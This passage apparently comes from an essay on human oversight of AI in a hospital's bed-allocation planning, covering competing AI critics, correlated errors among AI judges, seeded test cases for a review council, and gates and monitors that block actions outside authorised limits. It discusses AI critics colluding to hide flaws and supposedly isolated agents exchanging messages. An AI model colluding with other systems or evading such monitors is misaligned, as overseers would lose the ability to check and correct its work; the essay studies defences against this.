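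Excluding AI from the committee's work also removes the rival system that might identify the missing hospital. A council could keep most of Rivelli's protection by collecting the rival system's objections before deliberating without either system. If the council confirmed the omission by telephone, it would be refusing the plan because of the missing hospital, regardless of what first drew attention to it.

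### Making AI systems compete

Eric Drexler's essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* gives AI a larger role in checking plans. It proposes dividing a large task among many systems. Some compete to propose and criticise plans, and people choose a plan with advice from competing systems. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps, while other systems monitor the work and report to people. Drexler argues that people can get trustworthy answers from this arrangement without trusting any one system in it.

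The systems might collude, but Drexler argues that designers control the conditions that make collusion possible. Collusion is harder among many different systems with opposed goals, limited communication and one-off tasks, especially if a single defector can expose the scheme. For the bed plan, a hospital could use three AI critics from different developers, prevent them from communicating, and reward each for flaws that people confirm. An attempt by two critics to hide a flaw would then fail if the third reported it.

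This argument is good for flaws that people can recognise once somebody points them out. It is weaker when the dispute is about how much weight to give a value, because the critics may disagree and the council may be unable to tell which is right. The hospital would also have to test the separation, since OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages in July 2026.

Drexler is mainly concerned with deliberate deception. His remedy for collusion is to use diverse AI systems. This would also help against mistakes the systems share by accident, but the diversity may be hard to achieve.

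### AI assistants that make the same mistakes

Using AI to check AI is circular. The council uses a second system because it cannot fully check the first, but it cannot fully check the second either, and the same would be true of a third.

The circularity matters little when a critic points out a flaw that people can verify, such as a missing hospital. If the critic finds nothing, how much that should reassure the council depends on how often the critic errs on the same cases as the system it is checking.

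Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this overlap. They started from an existing measure that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they instead agree in this way on 91%, the score is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to use the probability each model gives to each answer, and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

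They then had nine AI judges mark other models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

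Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The tests were multiple-choice, and the models are now old. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern among accurate models, and found that models also shared more mistakes when they had the same developer or base architecture.

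Later studies estimate how many independent judges a panel of AI models is worth. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, the estimate is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine models from seven families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models as well as small ones with public weights.

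| Study | Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, each prompted in 2 ways | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 leading models and 5 small open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

When all nine of Kohli's AI judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Kohli estimates that groups of ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent judges, about twice as many as the AI panel. The tests counted an answer as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, so on ambiguous items the AI judges may have been marked wrong only for disagreeing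 with the majority.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were correct about 92% of the time on a standard test of comparing answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which means that when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. So if a hospital's system and its critic resembled two of these models, the critic would probably miss most of the system's mistakes.

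A weaker critic can be more useful. The small open models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the leading models. By the same arithmetic, a small model would be wrong in roughly 45% of the cases that a leading model got wrong. It would also be wrong in about a third of the cases that the leading model got right, so much of the council's time would go to false objections. Greater independence did not always make votes more accurate, either. On the same test, the mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

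These studies used short questions and pairs of answers, so their figures may not apply to a plan with 200 premises. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find which mistakes a panel's members share. A hospital could do this by giving each of its seeded cases to both the critics and the council and noting which flaws they all miss.

### Measuring the council with seeded cases

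To make a seeded case, someone outside the council takes a plan that experts have checked, plants one flaw in it and records the flaw. The council then receives the plan mixed in with real ones. If the council approves it, the person who planted the flaw stops the plan before it reaches the ward. The members learn about the flaw after they vote.

Suppose the council refuses 14 of 20 seeded cases. Its measured detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%, so it could plausibly be catching as few as half of such flaws or as many as five in six. If it refused 70 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 78%. At 28 hours of members' time per plan, reviewing 20 seeded cases takes 560 hours and reviewing 100 takes 2,800.

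The hospital also needs to know how often the council refuses sound plans. It could include 20 plans that experts have checked thoroughly and left unchanged. If the council refuses one of them, its wrongful refusal rate is 5%, with an interval of about 1% to 24%. The two rates together give a *d′* of about 2.2, somewhat below the careful council's 2.6.

An overall detection rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the 20 cases contain four each of wrong facts, bad forecasts, invalid inferences, unacceptable value weights and omissions. A council that catches all the wrong facts and bad forecasts, three of the invalid inferences, three of the unacceptable value weights and none of the omissions also scores 70%.

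When a test concerns value weights, the correct answer has to come from the members themselves. The hospital could take a weight that they rejected last year after long discussion and present it in another form. For example, if they had refused to favour younger patients, the seeded plan could forecast years of life gained instead of survival to discharge. Approving it would suggest that they had not understood that this forecast favours younger patients. The tester should first confirm that they still hold the earlier view.

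If the hospital adds five seeded cases to a year's 20 real plans, about six of the 25 will be flawed instead of one in 20, so members will expect flaws and probably look harder. They may become less alert once the tests stop, so the hospital should keep seeding cases permanently.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends using known-wrong cases to train members as well. The hospital should keep these cases separate from the test cases, or members will learn the tester's habits. It should also keep both sets from the system's developer, so that nobody trains the system on them.

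### Flaws that nobody can plant

People can plant only flaws they can construct. The tester can delete a hospital from the list, but cannot plant an error in a moral pattern that no person understands. The 70% therefore applies to flaws like those in the test, and the council may be much worse at catching others.

Let *s* be the share of real unsound plans whose flaws resemble the planted ones. Suppose the council catches 70% of these, and refuses the other unsound plans only as often as it refuses sound ones, which is 5% of the time. Its true detection rate is then

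0.70*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*)

The rate is 70% if *s* is 100%, 44% if *s* is 60%, and 18% if *s* is 20%. Nobody knows *s*, and it will probably fall as systems become more capable, because simple errors are likely to disappear first.

Another AI system could plant flaws that are harder to find, for instance by combining several reasonable premises into a rule that subtly disadvantages patients on dialysis. This would give the hospital a test that its own staff could not have written, but the hospital could score it only if people could confirm the flaw once the system explained it. The system that plants the flaws should come from a different source than the hospital's critics, because otherwise the two may share blind spots.

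The hospital could also test the procedure with reviewers who know less. It could take plans with flaws that a doctor or statistician can confirm, and give them to a panel that has no doctors or statisticians. If the panel catches nearly as many flaws as the full council, that is some evidence that the procedure works when reviewers know less than the system. If the full council catches 70% of the flaws and the panel catches 15%, the hospital should not rely on the procedure for plans that its experts cannot follow.

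Later events can reveal errors that nobody understood beforehand. Suppose the system gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of survival, and 55 survive. If the forecasts were right, between 30 and 50 would usually survive, so the forecasts are probably wrong. With only ten patients, anything from one to seven survivors would be unsurprising.

This check covers only part of the plan. The hospital never learns whether the 25 patients without beds would have survived with one, so the forecasts for them remain untested. Patients who got beds may also differ from those who didn't in ways that the records miss. Survival figures also can't determine what the value weights should be.

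### Override rates, review time and written reasons

Seeded cases take a lot of work to prepare, so institutions tend to prefer measures they can take from existing records. Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest override rates and review time as indicators of human oversight, along with a recorded justification for the kind of review used. But they acknowledge that no instrument yet measures whether review meaningfully changes outputs.

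An override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject or change, is as ambiguous as an approval rate. If it falls from 10% to 5%, the system may have improved or the members may have stopped checking carefully. Seeded cases, which contain deliberate errors, can help distinguish these explanations. If members still catch those errors at the same rate, that suggests the system's recommendations have improved.

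Measuring review time is useful mainly for exposing extreme cases, such as the average of 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each claim. A long review can still miss an important omission. For example, seven people can spend four hours on kidney results without noticing that a hospital is missing from them.

A council's written reasons for refusing a plan can be fluent but unrelated to the plan's flaw. They are much more informative when the tester has planted the flaw, because the tester can check whether the reasons identify it. If the council refuses 14 of 20 such plans but names the planted flaw in only 11, the other three refusals may have been lucky. Counting only the 11 gives a detection rate of 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 74%.

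The EDPS warns that adding a person to a decision does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. A hospital could respond to this warning by publishing its council's results on seeded cases. The law may eventually require something similar, since Langer, Lazar and Baum noted that standards for testing compliance with the AI Act's oversight requirements were still being developed when they wrote.

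### Approving rules and limits instead of decisions

Instead of approving every plan, a council could approve the rule for ranking patients once and let the hospital apply it. Rivelli recommends something close to this. He wants fixed algorithms that people have checked, rather than the AI itself, to control critical processes, although AI can help write those algorithms.

One such rule might rank patients by the years of life each would gain from a bed, count no more than ten years for anyone, and add two years for a patient already in a bed. A newcomer who would gain nine years would then rank below a patient in a bed who would gain eight, because the two added years bring the second patient's total to ten. Any council member or patient's family can work this out.

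Approving a rule also allows more thorough review. A council that spends 28 person-hours on each of 20 plans a year uses 560 person-hours. In the same time, each of the seven members could spend two working weeks studying one rule. They could apply it to last winter's patients, see whom it would have moved, and hear from families before the rule took effect.

The risk of reviewing rules instead of individual plans is that one mistake affects every decision. Suppose 5% of plans and 5% of rules are unsound, and the council catches 70% of unsound plans but 90% of unsound rules, because it has more time to review each rule. Reviewing 20 plans separately lets through an average of 0.3 unsound plans a year, while reviewing one rule that covers them all lets through an average of 0.1. But if the council approves an unsound rule, all 20 plans that year are unsound. A rule may also fail in circumstances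 that nobody foresaw, such as a new illness that mainly affects children.

A fixed rule can still be too complex for people to follow. A flow chart with 5,000 branches always gives the same answer to the same question, but no council could review it. Rivelli requires proposals that people can rationally assess, which excludes such a chart, along with anything useful the system knows that won't fit into a readable rule. The hospital could estimate this loss by comparing the full system with a readable rule on past patients. If the full system would have saved 31 people and the readable rule 30, using the readable rule would mean about one more death per plan, though the estimate depends on forecasts that nobody can fully check. Rivelli also lets fixed rules use probabilistic inputs, so an error in the survival forecasts could still affect the ranking.

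A third option is for the council to approve limits within which the system may act. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a gate that blocks any consequential action outside limits that people have authorised. An independently governed monitor watches the system, a simpler controller can take over, and the system can resume only after an accountable person allows it. Ahn describes a design but reports no working version or test results.

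For the hospital, the limits might let the system assign empty beds but not move anyone out of one. They could also stop it when its bed count differs from the ward's. Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest budgets for AI agents whose actions may be complete before anyone can review them, and a hospital could similarly cap the number of assignments per day. They also describe US Food and Drug Administration guidance that introduces plans for controlling changes to medical software in advance. A council could state which updates to the survival model its approval covers, so that any other update requires a new review.

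*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining these levels of oversight according to the stakes. People would approve the general arrangement, monitor the system as it runs, and decide individual cases themselves when the stakes are high or the person affected is vulnerable. The paper warns that people overseeing the system from above notice harm to individuals late, and that monitors need a way to tell bad actions from unusual ones. If dialysis patients suddenly stop getting beds, for example, the cause could be a fault in the system or a change in which patients are arriving.

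A hospital can test limits more directly than it can test judgement. In a rehearsal, it can instruct the system to move a patient without approval and see whether the gate blocks the move. Even a perfect gate enforces only written limits, so it would not catch an omission that nobody foresaw.
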